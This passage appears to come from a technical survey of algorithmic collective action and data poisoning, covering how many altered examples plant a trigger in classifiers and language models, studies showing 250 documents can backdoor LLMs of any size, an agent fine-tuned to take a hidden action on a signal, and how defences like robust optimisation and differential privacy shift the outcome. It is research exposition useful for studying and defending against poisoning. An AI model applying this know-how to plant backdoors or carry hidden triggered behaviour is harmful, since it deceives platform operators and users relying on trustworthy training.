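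If $Cr^2$ is greater than $1 + Cn\tau Rr$, raising the weights would reduce the total loss whenever the altered example scores below 1. The trained classifier must therefore give that example a score of at least 1. At test time, adding a large enough multiple of the example to any input outweighs the input's ordinary score.

The proof uses a random direction because, in a space with many dimensions, such a direction is nearly at right angles to most data. Even so, with 1,000 ordinary examples, $C = R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the altered example must be about 100 times as long as the longest ordinary one, and with 100,000 ordinary examples, about 10,000 times as long. If ordinary data have no component in that direction, $\tau$ is zero and any length above 1 works, whatever the size of the dataset.

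The same argument covers a group whose examples have ordinary size, although Peinemann and colleagues do not make this extension. If $k$ members all submit the same example of length $R$, they are certain to succeed when

$$k > \tau n + \frac{1}{CR^2}.$$

The term $\tau n$ is a share of the dataset, and $1/(CR^2)$ is a fixed number. With the values above, the group needs 102 members among 1,000 ordinary examples and 10,002 among 100,000. If no ordinary example uses the direction, the group needs two members in both cases. The share term covers the worst case, in which every ordinary example opposes the signal as strongly as possible.

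The required number of altered examples stays fixed only if $C$ does. Some training methods average the errors instead of summing them, while keeping the penalty on large weights the same. This makes $C$ proportional to $1/n$, so $1/(CR^2)$ grows with the dataset and even an unused signal requires altering a constant share of the examples.

For neural networks, the theorem needs more assumptions. It covers ReLU networks, in which each layer computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. The layers must be very wide and can't have the constant terms that most networks include. Their weights must start at random values and stay close to them during training. The attacker must know the architecture, the learning algorithm, the size of the training set, the range of the data, and a limit on how sharply the trained network's output changes near the altered example.

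In experiments on five classification datasets, one altered example was enough for the models to give the target label to every test input with the signal. The example often didn't need to be as long as the theorem prescribes. For a collection of 50,000 small photographs, it was no longer than the longest ordinary image, although the signal at test time was about four times that length. Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a platform would detect the example, and they acknowledge that the lengths for which success is proven can be orders of magnitude greater than those of ordinary examples.

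A lone freelancer could not use this method on the résumé classifier, because a language model represents each token by a vector that the user can't enlarge. The freelancer could only repeat the dash, and a résumé has limited space. Hardt and colleagues also found that the spacing of the dashes made little difference.

### 250 documents in training sets of different sizes

The best experimental evidence on whether the share or the number of altered examples matters comes from large language models, which generate text instead of choosing a label for it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest learned from 260 billion tokens of text, more than 20 times the standard amount for the smallest.

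The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through each training set. The documents linked an unusual string of characters to meaningless text, and the attack counted as a success if a model produced gibberish after the string but wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the link at similar stages of training, after seeing similar numbers of altered documents.

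The larger models in this comparison also had more training data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the altered documents. To separate the effects of model size and data, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. Success again depended mainly on the number of altered documents.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, separates the two factors more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a certain phrase appeared. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, 50 to 90 altered examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

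As the paper's title indicates, the number of altered examples needed for success is nearly constant across dataset sizes. A formula the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires about 17% more altered examples for 80% success. They warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. For continued training of another model, Pythia, their formula did not depend on dataset size.

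A linear classifier trained one example at a time helps explain why ordinary data makes so little difference. A résumé without the dash doesn't change the dash's weight, so more ordinary résumés add training steps without undoing what the altered résumés taught. In a neural network, all examples affect shared weights, so some interference is likely. In the language-model experiments, extended training on clean text alone gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

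If this explanation is right, the number of useful training steps should matter as well as the number of examples. Souly and colleagues found some evidence for this. Models adjust their parameters once per batch of examples. When altered examples made up a large part of each batch, the models needed more of them in total, perhaps because the same number of examples then produced fewer adjustments. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, also had a large effect. On GPT-3.5, 80% success took 20 altered examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as high.

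### When half the data is not enough

A high share of altered examples does not make up for having too few of them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model 161 times to perform a hidden action in response to a signal. They varied the number of altered examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of ordinary ones from 795 to 3,181, and they counted a run as successful if the model performed the action on at least 90% of inputs with the signal.

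No run with fewer than 750 altered examples succeeded, even when almost half of the dataset was altered. Success became common at about 1,000 altered examples and above. Near the threshold, success depended partly on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The ratio of altered to ordinary examples did affect whether the model limited the behaviour to inputs with the signal. Among successful runs, 31 of 36 models performed the action on at most 2% of inputs without the signal when altered examples did not outnumber ordinary ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. Ordinary examples teach a model when not to perform the action, so a group that wants the signal to stay hidden benefits from including enough of them. The success rate $S$ doesn't measure how often a model performs the action without the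 signal.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of altered examples. Their results support this only over a narrow range, since the amount of clean data varied by a factor of four and every successful run had at least 750 altered examples among a few thousand. The experiments show more convincingly that a large share of altered examples does not guarantee success. The tests by Souly and colleagues are much stronger evidence that a tiny share can be enough.

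### What carries over to classifiers?

The number of altered examples in these studies ranges from 20 to about 1,000, but the counts aren't directly comparable because the examples teach different things. A 250-document attack on a new model teaches it to produce long stretches of nonsense, and each document contains hundreds of tokens of nonsense. Each résumé supplies a single target label. The fine-tuned agent had to learn to take a specific action in response to an ordinary detail of its context, which is probably harder than associating a unique symbol with a label. No experiment has isolated how the complexity of the behaviour affects the number of examples needed, and Souly and colleagues leave that question to future work.

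Training schedules differ too. Hardt and colleagues trained their classifier for five passes over the résumés, so 100 altered résumés gave it about 500 chances to learn the dash. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the model saw each example once. A figure such as 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many freelancers a collective would need.

The weak dependence on ordinary data is more likely to carry over. A language model is a kind of classifier, because at each step it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary based on the preceding text. The signal changes which choice is most probable, just as the dash does for a résumé. If ordinary text never contains the signal, it provides no examples of a different choice following the signal.

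Two earlier results are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition needed about 50 examples in a training set of around 600,000, or 0.008%. The résumé experiment needed about 100 in 25,000, or 0.4%. The shares differ by a factor of nearly 50, but the numbers of examples differ only by a factor of two. The tasks and models were so different that the closeness of the two numbers may be a coincidence. A direct test would be to plant the same signal in 100 résumés in training sets of very different sizes.

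### When does the share matter again?

The number of altered documents needed stayed nearly constant for signals that appeared nowhere else in the training data. If the signal were instead a common word that one in 1,000 unaltered documents already contained, a training set ten times larger would have ten times as many counterexamples, and an attacker would need roughly ten times as many altered documents to outweigh them.

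A group therefore needs enough examples for the model to learn the signal, and enough to outweigh the people who use the signal by accident. As a rough guide, it needs the larger of these two numbers. The table assumes that learning takes 100 examples, as in the résumé experiment, and calculates the second number from the population theorem, with a 90% success rate and the least favourable suboptimality gap ($\Delta = 1$).

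| Examples in the training set | Members needed if nobody else uses the signal | If 1 person in 100,000 does | If 1 person in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 | 990,000 |

On these assumptions, the number required for learning sets the group's minimum size as long as no more than about ten people in the whole training set use the signal by accident. Above that, the group needs ten members for each accidental user, and its critical mass becomes a fixed share of the platform. The table is approximate. When the two requirements are about equal, the group probably needs more members than either, and the figure of 100 comes from a single model and dataset. The theorem's requirement can also be much too high, as it was for the simulated car platform.

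A large platform is therefore easier to steer with a symbol that nobody else uses, because the same 100 people are a smaller share of its users. But a symbol that seems unused in a small sample is more likely to have some accidental users among 100 million people, and a handful of them is enough to make the share of altered examples matter again.

Success also depends on how many altered examples reach the training set. If a platform with ten million users trains on a random sample of 25,000 of them, the collective needs about 40,000 members, or 0.4% of all users, for about 100 to end up in the sample, even if its signal is unique.

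## How does the choice of learning algorithm change the outcome?

A group can get enough altered examples into the training set and still fail, depending on how the platform trains its model. The population theorem distinguishes between learning algorithms only by the classifier's suboptimality $\varepsilon$. But some algorithms give certain examples more weight than others, some learn simple features long before complicated ones, and some limit the influence of any single example. The same 100 résumés in the same dataset can have quite different effects depending on the algorithm.

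### Stopping early

In the résumé experiment, Hardt and colleagues compared one to five passes over the data and found that more passes made the collective more successful, whether or not its members could change their labels. They attribute this to the smaller $\varepsilon$ of a better-trained model.

The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their formula. If nobody else uses the signal, the formula guarantees complete success for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. A model that misses the signal after one pass must therefore be at least one half away from optimal on résumés with the dash, however well it classifies ordinary ones. The outcome depends on how quickly the model learns the signal, which a single measure of the whole classifier's quality doesn't capture.

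A platform could cut training short to weaken a collective, but the model would also learn less about ordinary résumés.

### Effective size

Some algorithms count certain examples more than once. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are members and that the algorithm counts each member's example five times and everyone else's once. The members then have a weight of 500 out of 10,400, so they influence training as if they were 4.8% of the platform instead of 1%. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, call this share the effective size. If $w(x,y)$ is the weight of an example,

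$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\left[w(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{(x,y)\text{ is in the collective}\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_P\left[w(x,y)\right]} .$$

No platform would knowingly favour a collective in this way, but it might do so by accident while trying to be fair. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall and badly on a small group of people. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error in the worst case over a set $Q$ of distributions close to the training data:

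$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in Q} \; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on one example. The set $Q$ includes distributions in which a badly served minority is more common than it really is, so the model has to work for that minority too. It can also include distributions in which a collective is larger than it really is. If $Q$ contains everything within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\rho$ from the training data (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) and nobody else uses the signal, Ben-Dov and colleagues' argument puts at least one distribution in $Q$ with a collective of size

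$$\alpha + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\rho}{\ln(1/\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is about 3%. (The published formula omits the factor $1-\alpha$. The proof doesn't support this, but the omission matters little for a small group.) The result shows only that such a distribution is in the set, and the algorithm may never use it.

Practical methods find the badly served examples by looking for mistakes. Just Train Twice, or JTT, trains a first model briefly, counts every example that this model got wrong $\lambda$ times, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. If $e$ is the first model's error rate on all the training data and $e_C$ its error rate on the members' examples, then

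$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,\frac{\lambda e_C + 1 - e_C}{\lambda e + 1 - e} .$$

A collective gains influence if the first model has a higher error rate on the collective's examples than on the data as a whole. Suppose $\lambda = 20$ and the first model gets 10% of outsiders' examples wrong. If the collective is 1% of the platform, it is too small for a briefly trained model to learn its signal, so the error rate on its examples might be 90%, which raises its effective size to 5.9%. If the collective is 20% of the platform, the first model might already have learned the signal and get only 2% of the members' examples wrong. The effective size is then 10.6%, about half the actual size.

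### When a larger group does worse

Ben-Dov and colleagues tested JTT on points spread evenly over a square, with one label for the left half and another for the right. The collective wanted one label for the whole lower half, so members moved their points there and gave them that label. The researchers also tested a related method, Learning from Failure, which trains two models side by side and gives more weight to examples the first does badly on. With both methods, small collectives were more successful than with ordinary training, but they became less successful than with ordinary training once they made up about 20% of the data.

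An idealised version of this experiment, which is not in the paper, shows how success can fall as a collective grows. It assumes that both of JTT's models are optimal for the data they see and that $\lambda = 5$. Outsiders oppose the collective only in the lower quarter of the square where the ordinary label is not the target. Half of all points already have the target label, so success is 50% if the collective loses that quarter and 100% if it wins.

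| Actual size | Success with ordinary training | Effective size under JTT | Success under JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

At 10%, the first model predicts the outsiders' labels in the contested quarter, so the members' examples there count as mistakes and get five times the weight. At 40%, the first model predicts the members' labels there, so the outsiders' examples get the extra weight instead. That is enough to make the final model predict the outsiders' labels in that quarter.

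Both of these groups have an effective size of 25%, but one succeeds and the other fails. The effective size records how much weight the members have in total, while the outcome depends on where they have it. Ben-Dov and colleagues' version of the population theorem therefore includes a correction $c$. For an optimal classifier,

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha_{\text{eff}}}{\alpha_{\text{eff}}}\,(\Delta\xi + c), \qquad c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^*}\left[\frac{\Delta_x^{w}\,P_0^{w}(x)}{P^{*w}(x)} - \frac{\Delta_x\,P_0(x)}{P^*(x)}\right],$$

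where the superscript $w$ marks quantities after weighting. In the example, $c$ is $-0.10$ for the group of 10% and $+0.375$ for the group of 40%. A real collective couldn't calculate it in advance, because the weights depend on a model that the platform hasn't trained yet.

Ben-Dov and colleagues' second test used a signal closer to a hidden one than the square did, where half of the ordinary points already lie in the signal set. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and changed every second pixel in every second row by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is invisible to the eye. Small groups again did better with the two reweighting methods, but the advantage reversed at about 10% of the data. Most collectives in this literature are far below that size, so a platform that adopts such a method for fairness should expect them to become more influential.

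### Who supplies the validation data?

CVaR-DRO, another robust method, reweights the examples throughout training. At every step it leaves out the examples in the current batch that the model handles best and trains on the rest. Once the model has learned the signal, the members' examples drop out and the model can forget the signal, until errors on those examples bring them back. When Ben-Dov and colleagues trained a model this way on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, with a collective of 30%, the collective's success swung between its highest and lowest levels from one pass over the data to the next.

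The outcome depends on when the platform stops training. A common rule is to keep the version of the model that is most accurate on a validation set, which is data held back from training. When this set contained no altered examples, the rule selected versions in which the collective had no success. When the set included altered examples, the collective's share of the validation data mattered much more than its share of the training data.

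With ordinary training, the validation data made little difference. A collective with 10% of the training data was almost fully successful, while one with 0.1% never got above 40% success, even when its altered examples made up the whole validation set. A platform that uses CVaR-DRO could protect itself by checking its model on data it has collected independently. If it splits users' data at random instead, the collective has about the same share of the training and validation sets.

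### Features that the model overlooks

Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, each changing the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Neural networks trained this way tend to learn simple patterns first, and they may make little use of a complicated pattern if a simple one already predicts the labels. Ben-Dov and colleagues used three artificial datasets to test whether a collective can exploit this tendency.

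In the first, two features each determine the label. One separates the labels with a single dividing line, while the other alternates between them across two, four, six or eight bands. The collective tied its label to half of the banded feature's range and was more successful with more bands. With many bands, the model relied on the simple feature, so the ordinary labels along the banded feature interfered less with the collective's signal. The effect was modest, with success rates between roughly 35% and 55% for collectives of up to 25%.

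The second dataset pairs a photograph of a truck or a car with a handwritten zero or one. The photograph determines the label, and the researchers varied how often the digit agreed with it. Members of the collective replaced their photograph with one of 100 chosen pictures and labeled the example "truck". The collective did worse when the digit reliably predicted the label, because the model could then classify by the digit alone and relied little on the photograph, which carried the signal.

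In the third dataset, a banded feature determines the label and a simple feature is unrelated to it. The collective put its signal in the simple feature. A smaller collective was enough when there were more bands, because a model that stops training early has learned the simple signal but not yet the complicated rule that conflicts with it. Short training therefore helps a collective whose signal is easier to learn than the ordinary labels, although it hurt the collective in the résumé experiment.

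The experiments suggest that a good signal is easy for the model to learn and uses a feature the model doesn't need for ordinary predictions. An unused dash has both properties. The evidence is indirect because the signals in the two-feature datasets were common and the collectives were often large. The paper attributes the effect to SGD, but according to its appendix, all the experiments used Adam, a variant that adapts the size of each step.

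Ben-Dov and colleagues' theorem for biased algorithms replaces the base distribution with an imaginary one, $Q_0$, that lacks whatever the algorithm overlooks. Let $\omega$ be the share of the collective's altered inputs on which the trained classifier disagrees with the optimal classifier for $\alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)Q_0$. Then, for every choice of $Q_0$,

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{\omega}{1-\omega} - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,Q_0(X^*)\,\Delta_{Q_0} .$$

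Here $\Delta_{Q_0}$ is the suboptimality gap under $Q_0$. A signal that is common in reality can be rare in $Q_0$, which makes the last term small. In the paper's example, a collective of 10% uses a signal that 10% of ordinary inputs already carry, so the original theorem guarantees only 10% success. An algorithm that learns one simple feature and then memorises its mistakes gives the collective complete success. It also mislabels every ordinary input that carries the signal, which harms outsiders but isn't counted in the success rate.

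The theorem is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it, because finding $\omega$ requires knowing how the trained classifier treats inputs that carry the signal. Anyone who knows that can measure the success rate directly.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's record. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $A$ of possible trained models,

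$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta_{\text{DP}} .$$

The number $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ is the privacy budget (unrelated to the classifier's suboptimality), and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The term $\delta_{\text{DP}}$ allows a very small chance of exceeding the limit.

This guarantee protects individuals and hardly restricts groups. Suppose that, without the collective, the trained model would have a 1% chance of giving the target label to a particular input with the signal. If $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} = 1$ and $\delta_{\text{DP}}$ is negligible, one member can raise this chance to 2.7% at most. Each further member multiplies the limit by another 2.7, so with five members it is 148%, which is no limit at all. A collective of 100 has nothing to fear from the definition itself, but the usual method of satisfying it gets in the way. That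 method, differentially private SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch, which is the change in the parameters that this example calls for.
2. It clips each gradient, shortening any that is longer than a threshold $C$ to exactly that length.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, along with random noise that has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ in every direction.
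4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters.

Clipping weakens the examples that a collective relies on most. Without clipping, a database administrator's résumé with the tag "web developer" can push that tag's score up nineteen times as strongly as a typical web developer's résumé (0.95 against 0.05). With a clipping threshold equivalent to 0.2, it can push the score up only four times as strongly.

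The size of the noise does not depend on how many members the collective has. If training uses each of $k$ altered examples $E$ times in $T$ steps, their pushes in the signal's direction add up to at most $kEC$, while the noise in that direction typically adds up to $\sigma C\sqrt{T}$. By this rough calculation, doubling the noise means the collective needs twice as many members for its signal to stand out as clearly.

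### A group that responds at every step

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, prove a bound for differentially private training. They build on a result by Hardt and colleagues about a far more powerful collective, which sees the model's parameters $\theta_t$ at every training step and chooses new data in response. This collective tries to move the model to target parameters $\theta^*$, and its success after $T$ steps is $-\|\theta_T - \theta^*\|$, the negative of the remaining distance.

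In this gradient-control strategy, the members find data whose average gradient is

$$g' = -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g_0 + \kappa\,(\theta_t - \theta^*),$$

where $g_0$ is the average gradient of ordinary data and $\kappa$ is a positive number. The first part cancels everything the model would have learned from outsiders. Only the second part is left in the mixture, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

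$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta\alpha\kappa)\,(\theta_t - \theta^*) .$$

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 1%, less than 1% of the original distance is left after 500 steps. The argument holds even for neural networks, whose loss can have many separate low points.

The strategy assumes that participants can see the model's parameters and submit new data at every training step, which rules out most platforms. A freelancer who uploads a résumé can do neither. Hardt and colleagues say this access is typical of federated learning, where users' own devices take part in the training. Even there, a collective of 1% would need data with an average gradient 99 times as large as that of ordinary data just to cancel the ordinary gradient. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy is harder for small groups and when ordinary gradients are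 large.

With clipping and noise, Solanki and colleagues' bound is

$$S_T \ge -(1-\eta\alpha\kappa)^T\,\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\| \;-\; \frac{\sigma C}{b}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\alpha\kappa)^T}{\alpha\kappa}\left(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{1}{q}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is its smallest value on the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$, $b$ is the smallest batch size, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $q$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the distance that would remain without noise, and it shrinks with every step. The second is the distance added by the privacy noise. It levels off but never disappears, so longer training can't bring the model all the way to the collective's goal. A larger collective reduces both terms. A higher clipping threshold has mixed effects, because it allows members' gradients to be longer but also increases the noise.

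The theorem assumes that the collective can cancel the average gradient of ordinary data, which clipping makes difficult. No member's gradient can be longer than $C$, so a collective of 1% can cancel the average clipped gradient of ordinary data only if that average is shorter than about $C/99$. The theorem also requires the strategy to work only on the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$, but noise pushes the parameters off that line, so the strategy has to work wherever training leads. Both assumptions favor the collective, but the proof also overstates the effect of noise by adding up the noise from separate steps as if it always pointed the same way. If each step removes 1% of the remaining distance to $\theta^*$ and batches are of equal size, the penalty levels off at 100 times the noise of a single step, whereas independent noise would add up to about seven times. The bound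 is therefore best read as showing only that more noise hurts the collective and more members help it.

### What does privacy cost the platform?

Solanki and colleagues used the ordinary feature–label strategy, without adapting it during training, and measured success by the model's predictions. They tested it on the résumé collection with the usual dash, two image collections (MNIST and CIFAR-10) with either a small patch or a faint grid, and records of a bank's marketing campaign with a shift in one feature. They set the clipping threshold at the median gradient length and tried six privacy budgets from 15 down to 1.

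On all four datasets, the collective needed a larger critical mass for near-perfect success when the privacy budget was smaller. The same was true with lower and higher clipping thresholds, and on the image collections with an automatic clipping method. Solanki and colleagues plot success against collective size but don't tabulate the critical masses, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its magnitude. They conclude that platforms can't use privacy to keep out a sizeable collective without making their own models uncompetitive. The accuracy figures support this conclusion more strongly for some tasks than for others.

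| Dataset | No privacy | Budget of 15 | Budget of 5 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10, although a lower clipping threshold reduces the drop, giving 73% accuracy at a budget of 15 and 57% at a budget of 1. Accuracy hardly falls on the bank data, so a platform with a similar task could raise the critical mass while losing almost no accuracy.

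The résumé figures may overstate how well the private models perform. They count correct yes-or-no decisions about ten skills, so a model gets credit for every skill it rightly leaves out. Accuracy stays at 86% for every privacy budget, which could mean that the private models learned little beyond how common each skill is. If so, the loss of useful predictions is greater than ten points, and a dash would be only one of many things the models failed to learn.

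Members may want some privacy too, because altering their data could expose them to retaliation. Solanki and colleagues add a simple cost model in which a smaller privacy budget makes it harder to recruit enough people, while a larger one makes individual members easier to identify. The collective's total cost is lowest at an intermediate budget, but its exact value depends on constants they chose arbitrarily.

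### Honest minorities

A planted signal is a rare feature that goes with one label, but many genuine patterns also fit that description. Suppose 100 freelancers labeled "database administrator" hold a foreign database certificate that appears in no other résumé, and the rest of their text looks like a web developer's. A model should learn to associate the certificate with that label. During training, however, those résumés look much like ones in which a collective has planted a signal, because in both cases a rare term goes with a label that the other words contradict.

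The clipping and noise in differentially private training make both patterns harder to learn. Ben-Dov et al. and Solanki et al. cite earlier research in which such training reduced accuracy for minority groups, but neither paper measures this. Stopping training early presumably has a similar effect on any pattern that takes many repetitions to learn. Robust optimisation helps the certificate holders, as intended, and helps a small collective for the same reason.

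Independent validation data seem more selective, since they can include people with the certificate and leave out the dash. But the platform has to know in advance which minorities to include. If it overlooks the certificate holders, choosing the most accurate version of the model could remove their pattern along with the collective's, and the platform would not see the loss in the validation score.

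## What happens when members make mistakes or several groups act at once?

The results so far assume a single group whose members all follow the instructions. In a real campaign, some freelancers would paste the wrong symbol or list the wrong skill, and a second group might plant its own signal in the same training data. Both problems have the same mathematical form because each gives the platform altered examples that the first group's rule did not produce.

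### Members who get it wrong

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, divide a collective into members who apply the rule correctly, a share $\alpha_1$ of the platform, and members who apply some faulty version of it, a share $\alpha_2$. The platform then trains on

$$P = \alpha_1 P_1 + \alpha_2 P_2 + (1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)P_0 .$$

Their proof follows the single-group theorem with one more source of opposition. For an optimal classifier and members who can change labels,

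$$S \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\,P_2(X^*)\,\Delta_2 - \frac{1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\,\Delta\,\xi .$$

$P_2(X^*)$, which the paper calls cross-signal overlap, is the share of faulty examples that still carry the correct signal. $\Delta_2$ is the suboptimality gap among the faulty examples.

On the earlier platform with 100,000 résumés, 1,000 members who all follow the instructions correctly have a guarantee of 90.1%. If 250 of them use the wrong symbol, their examples fall outside the signal set, so $P_2(X^*) = 0$ and the guarantee falls only to 86.8%. If those 250 instead use the right symbol but all list the wrong label, "software developer" instead of "web developer", their examples counteract those of the other members. $P_2(X^*)$ and $\Delta_2$ are then both 1, and the guarantee falls to 53.5%.

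According to the formula, scattered label errors do much less damage. If the 250 members pick their labels at random and all ten labels are equally likely, no label is more common than the others among their examples. $\Delta_2$ is then zero, and the guarantee is again 86.8%.

Karan and colleagues tested the effect of members' mistakes on the résumé classifier, using 20,000 training résumés and 15 runs per condition. Members were supposed to insert a curly bracket after every twentieth word, and the target was usually "software developer". Faulty members used a different character, put the bracket in random places, or did both. In some conditions, their résumés also got a random label.

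Groups that made up at least 0.5% of the training data (100 résumés) lost little of their success when up to half of their members made mistakes only in the text. When members got the labels wrong too, the success rate of a 0.5% group fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. About half of the people in the collection are software developers anyway, so a rate below 60% may mean that the group had lost most of its influence.

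The formula doesn't predict this drop. These faulty members combined a wrong character with a random label, and in the formula either mistake alone removes the penalty term. The model probably lumps the characters together in part and learns something like "odd punctuation at regular intervals". If every résumé with that pattern has the target label, training can keep strengthening the association. If a third have other labels, the best-fitting association is only moderately strong, and the ordinary words in a résumé can outweigh it.

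In one comparison in the paper, a group of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and 5 faulty ones, and the larger had about 60 correct and 40 faulty. The larger group did worse despite having more correct examples, so its faulty examples must have done harm.

Karan and colleagues conclude that an organiser may do better by coordinating a small group tightly than by recruiting more people. They compare this with the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that small, homogeneous groups are better at managing shared resources. But the advice depends on the kind of mistake. Putting the right character in the wrong places did less damage than using a wrong character, which fits the earlier result that the spacing of the dash hardly mattered. An organiser with limited time should check labels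 first, then the symbol, and spacing last.

Success fell more gradually with errors for groups that change only their text, but these groups were also far larger, at up to half of the training data. Mistakes reduced their success more when the target label was rare ("database administrator") than when it was common. The opposite was true for groups that also change labels, at least when they made up 0.25% or more of the data.

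### Two signals in the same data

With $M$ groups, of sizes $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_M$, the training distribution becomes

$$P = \sum_{c=1}^{M} \alpha_c P_c + \Big(1-\sum_{c=1}^{M}\alpha_c\Big)P_0 .$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the groups can affect each other. On a platform with 100,000 people, the first group has 150 members and wants its symbol to mean "web developer". The second group has 200 members. About 100 outsiders use each symbol by accident. These outsiders are all software developers, and their résumés are as varied as the members'. The classifier is optimal, so it predicts the label with the most examples.

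| What the second group plants | Examples with the first group's symbol | First group's success | Second group's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different symbol | 150 web developers, 100 software developers | 100% | 100% |
| The same symbol with the same label | 350 web developers, 100 software developers | 100% | 100% |
| The same symbol with "database administrator" | 150 web developers, 200 database administrators, 100 software developers | 0% | 100% |

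Neither group needed the other's help here, but smaller groups might. Two groups of 60 acting separately would each lose to the 100 accidental users, but they would win if they shared a symbol and a label.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, each group inserted a character after every twentieth word of its members' texts and changed their labels. The researchers measured success by how often the trained model's top prediction was the target label, over 10 runs per condition. When equal-sized groups used the same character for different labels, both became less successful. When they used different characters for the same label, neither became noticeably less successful.

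Surprisingly, two groups could interfere with each other even when they used different characters and different labels. When neither character occurred in the original résumés, groups that had each reached nearly 100% alone fell to as little as about 25% together. When both characters occurred a few times in the original résumés, the groups did not interfere, and at low participation the second group even helped the first.

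The cause was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. It converted both characters to the same token, probably one that stands for anything outside its vocabulary. The groups were therefore planting the same signal with conflicting labels, although their résumés looked different to human readers. When the group sizes varied, one group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

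The organisers of two groups, each looking for a rare signal, might well both pick an exotic character. A token in the model's vocabulary that nobody uses is safer, but an outsider may not know which model the platform runs.

The researchers also added a third group in a few runs. When all three groups wanted the same label, the third had only a minor effect on the first two. When the third wanted the same label as one of two conflicting groups, it strengthened that group and weakened the other.

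### How the bounds count other groups

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the single-group theorem to any number of groups. If group $c$ can change labels and the classifier is optimal, its success rate is at least

$$S_c \ge 1 - \frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\alpha_c}\,\Delta_c\,\xi_c - \frac{\bar\alpha-\alpha_c-\beta_c}{\alpha_c}\,\xi_{\text{cross}} .$$

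Here $\bar\alpha$ is the combined size of all the groups, and $\beta_c$ is the combined size of the other groups with the same target label as group $c$, so the numerator of the last fraction is the combined size of the groups with a different target label. The overlap $\xi_{\text{cross}}$ is an upper bound on the share of any other group's altered examples that fall into group $c$'s signal set.

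Suppose three groups each make up 1% of a platform, and two of them want the same label. With $\xi_c = 0.001$ and $\Delta_c = 1$, each of those two has a guarantee of 90.3% if no signals overlap. The guarantee falls to 80.3% if 10% of the third group's examples carry the other two groups' signals, and it disappears if all of them do.

The formula doesn't count a group with the same target as opposition to group $c$, but it doesn't count that group's examples in favour of group $c$ either. *Sync or Sink* gives a bound that also leaves out help from allies, because its gap $\Delta_2$ can never be negative. Neither bound would guarantee anything to the two groups of 60 that succeed together.

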